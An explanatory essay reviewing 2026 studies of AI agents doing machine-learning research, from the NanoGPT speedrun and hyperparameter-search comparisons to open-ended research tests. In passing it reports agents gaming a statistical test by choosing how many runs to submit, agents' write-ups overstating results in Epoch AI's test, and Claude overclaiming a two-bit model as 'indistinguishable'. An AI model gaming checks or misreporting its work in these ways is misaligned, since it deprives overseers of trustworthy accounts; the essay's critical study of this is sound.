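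*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs with 18 language models on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times on fixed seeds that it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, a threshold that a version with no real advantage would meet about once in a thousand tries. These checks were stricter than those in earlier experiments, where some agents had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to submit.

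The threshold limits the chance that any one claim passes by luck, but an agent can make many claims. Fifty worthless claims would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false record. Each claim also uses the same eight seeds, so an agent that keeps submitting could gradually select changes that suit those seeds.

The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The best human result was 2,600. These are some of the results:

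| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Days taken | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's early lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is much too large to be explained by chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so selection also inflates the best results somewhat.

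Most of the agents had similar ideas, and the better ones differed mainly in how they handled noise. Weaker agents dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. In 42 runs, agents discovered that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always do arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller gains by comparing two versions on one seed.

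### Agents against search algorithms

The easiest way to test Karpathy's claim about older methods is to give those methods the same task. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch's small model of about 50 million weights. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute trials, and ran every search with three seeds.

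For the methods that needed a fixed search space, a program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, including the depth of the network, two batch sizes and four learning rates. The researchers set the ranges by hand. The nine methods were:

- four search algorithms: random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES;
- two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model takes the place of the surrogate in Bayesian optimization;
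- an agent that chose values for the 14 hyperparameters;
- an agent that could rewrite the training code, as in Karpathy's loop;
- Centaur, a new method that combines CMA-ES with a language model.

The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights. Ferreira and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6 in Centaur and in the agent that edits code. Every search started from Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991.

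| Method | Average best score, in bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
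| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent choosing 14 hyperparameters, Qwen | 0.9904 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent with Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE, but the gap is only 0.0002. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for the agent. With three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019, roughly ten times the gap, so this is a tie. Centaur's lead over TPE is 0.0029 with Opus 4.6, a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive. With Qwen, the lead is 0.0005, less than half its standard error.

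Unlike Karpathy's, these agents also had no tools and couldn't look anything up, and the agent editing code had to return a complete new program in a single reply. But the 24 hours didn't include the time the language models took to choose each trial, which favours them over TPE.

### Why running out of memory mattered

A configuration with too many layers or too large a batch exceeds the GPU's memory and crashes within about 30 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100 so that the search algorithms would learn to avoid such configurations. TPE and CMA-ES learned to do so, but the original version of LLAMBO, which was given the earlier failures, crashed almost as often as random search. The researchers take this as a sign that language models of this size lose track of a long search, and conclude that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of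 configurations.

The table only partly supports this. SMAC did well even though 36% of its trials crashed, while the agent choosing 14 hyperparameters hardly ever had a crash and finished last. That agent made tiny changes to the starting configuration and never got far from it.

Crashes also wasted little training time because the crashed runs were short. Random search still completed about 250 trials, compared with 282 for TPE. A high crash rate may therefore matter mainly as a symptom of a broader problem, since a method that keeps proposing networks too large for the GPU is probably failing to learn other things from its results as well.

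### How Centaur works

CMA-ES, the search algorithm inside Centaur, draws each configuration x from a multivariate normal distribution:

x ~ N(μ, σ²C)

Here μ is the configuration at the centre, σ is the overall step size, and C is a matrix that describes which hyperparameters tend to change together. CMA-ES then uses the scores to move μ towards the better configurations and to adjust σ and C.

Centaur lets CMA-ES choose 70% of the trials. On the other 30%, it gives the language model CMA-ES's proposal, the values of μ, σ and C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can accept the proposal or replace it, and Qwen replaced it every time. CMA-ES learns from the score either way. Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because its state is easy to put into a prompt. μ is a configuration, and σ is a single number.

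In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPU hardware. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3 and restricted every attention layer to nearby words, which saves memory. This configuration got the best score so far in that search. But nobody trained CMA-ES's original proposal, so it's unclear whether the changes helped, or which ones did.

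In that search, the language model chose 88 of the 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7%, compared with 10% for CMA-ES. Ferreira and colleagues count the six improvements as evidence that the language model contributes something, but any benefit may be mostly indirect. One of the three searches using CMA-ES alone went poorly, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0036. With Qwen added, this fell to 0.0005, perhaps because an occasional sensible configuration redirects a search that is going badly.

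Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen chose 80% of the trials, Centaur scored 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES alone. With a much smaller model of 0.8 billion weights choosing 10%, it scored 0.9744, almost as good as with Opus 4.6 choosing 30%. These tests used two seeds per setting, so the exact best share is uncertain, but the share is another hyper-hyperparameter that someone has to set.

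Newer language models may have changed the ranking. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between TPE and agents with the newer models.

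### Whether agents do more than tune numbers

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) argues from 10,469 experiments that agents that can rewrite code do more than tune settings such as learning rates. For 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed networks for detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Each network combined a backbone, which turns video frames into numbers, with an encoder, which tracks how those numbers change over time. Li found that the choice of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variance in scores.

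That figure comes from only 838 experiments, because most of the others had unreadable records or ran before people fixed serious bugs. The agents also tried some architectures far more often than others. When Li took ten experiments from each, architecture explained 50% of the variance.

A larger problem is that this percentage measures how much architecture matters in the search space, regardless of what searches it. If one backbone is much better than the rest, random search will give a high percentage too. For example, in Li's check on a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 configurations that were chosen at random rather than by an agent.

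Li's comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. But Li started counting experiments after the last bug fix, when the agents had already seen the results of thousands of experiments and settled on the winning backbone. Random search had no earlier results to use, and its best configurations used the same backbone. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best result of the whole project.

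Some direct evidence supports Li's conclusion. The agents proposed combining three backbones in one network, an option missing from the original search space, and the best of these networks ranked tenth. A search algorithm confined to the original space could not have made this design change.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects and classified the agents' changes. They then used the resulting code to train models from scratch and scored the results with a test the agents had never seen. Of 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters, model size or training length without changing how the model learns. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule or the data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141, on a scale where the original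 code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

The deeper changes may not have caused the higher scores, because agents set to reason for longer made such changes more often and may also have written better code. But Chi and colleagues show that agents can redesign an algorithm, though the agents did so less than half the time.

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found that agents using GPT-5-mini on tables of data often stopped without tuning hyperparameters, although they had plenty of computing time left. Telling one agent to tune raised its average score on seven of nine tasks, but the largest gains seem to come from fewer failures. On one task, only six of ten runs without that instruction produced a valid answer, and those six averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero gives an average of 0.581. If all ten runs had scored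 0.969, the average would have been 0.388 higher, which is exactly the largest improvement Au and colleagues report.

### Agents without a score to climb

Autoresearch gives the agent a score to improve and a result every five minutes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that inventing a new method is harder, based on a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had published in a recent paper, which the underlying language models had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

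The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated the results, which Owen and Bye reflect in their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it does show that Fable 5's success on the speedrun doesn't carry over to every kind of machine learning research.

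Agents can also overstate their own results in ordinary tuning. Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “autoresearch”*, describes how Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to make a very large language model work on a laptop. Claude stored most of the weights with two bits each and reported that the output was "indistinguishable" from a four-bit version. Willison noticed that the tests behind this claim were limited. Woods later found that the two-bit version could no longer use software tools reliably, and switched to four bits.

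Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and GPU time.

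The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with promising ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or hand-picked datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

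Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, unlike in the write-ups from Epoch AI's test. The agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence went against. Their mistake was to draw a broad negative conclusion from a few weak tests. One reviewer called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal would work.

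AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* covers only two questions. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the researchers also acknowledge being known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can judge. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

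### What an agent's log makes reproducible

Autoresearch adds a row to a table for each trial, including failures, so an agent's tuning budget is easy to count. A reader who sees that an agent tried 700 changes can allow for the luck that comes with so many tries. This works only if researchers publish every log. If they run ten agents and publish only the best one's log, they hide nine-tenths of the budget.

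The agent saves each version with a description before training it, so the log also records what the agent meant to try. This makes it harder to invent a hypothesis afterwards. But a description such as "try depth=10" predicts very little, and a researcher can still make up an explanation for the final set of changes when writing the paper.

Anyone with the code, the data and similar hardware can retrain the versions the agent kept, though scores may differ slightly because GPU runs vary. The rejected versions are harder to recover, since the loop removes them from the project's main history and may leave only a description and a score.

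A complete log can still be wrong about what ran. In Li's project, the program ignored the loss function setting until someone noticed on 26 February, and it used one method of combining video frames regardless of the configuration. The configurations saved before then therefore don't match the networks that were trained. Because of another bug, 8,730 experiments were scored on contaminated test data. The agents fixed dozens of crashes by themselves, but people had to find these errors, which produced plausible scores and no error message. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments had configuration records complete enough for Li to analyse.

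Readers can't replay an agent's search as they could replay a random search from its seed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run with the same instructions will propose different changes, and the company that provides the model may withdraw it. Readers can still run the same agent many times and measure how much the results vary, as Prime Intellect did.

The reasons for the agents' decisions are only partly available. Ferreira and colleagues required the code-editing agent to explain each change in one line, which is more than most people write down while tuning by hand. But a language model can produce a sensible explanation that had little to do with its choice. Prime Intellect published the reasoning text only for models with open weights, so readers have less evidence of why Fable 5 and Opus 5, the two that did best, made their choices.

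An agent can keep perfect records and still do poor research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent wrote a single script that reproduces every result in its paper, but the reviewers rejected both papers.
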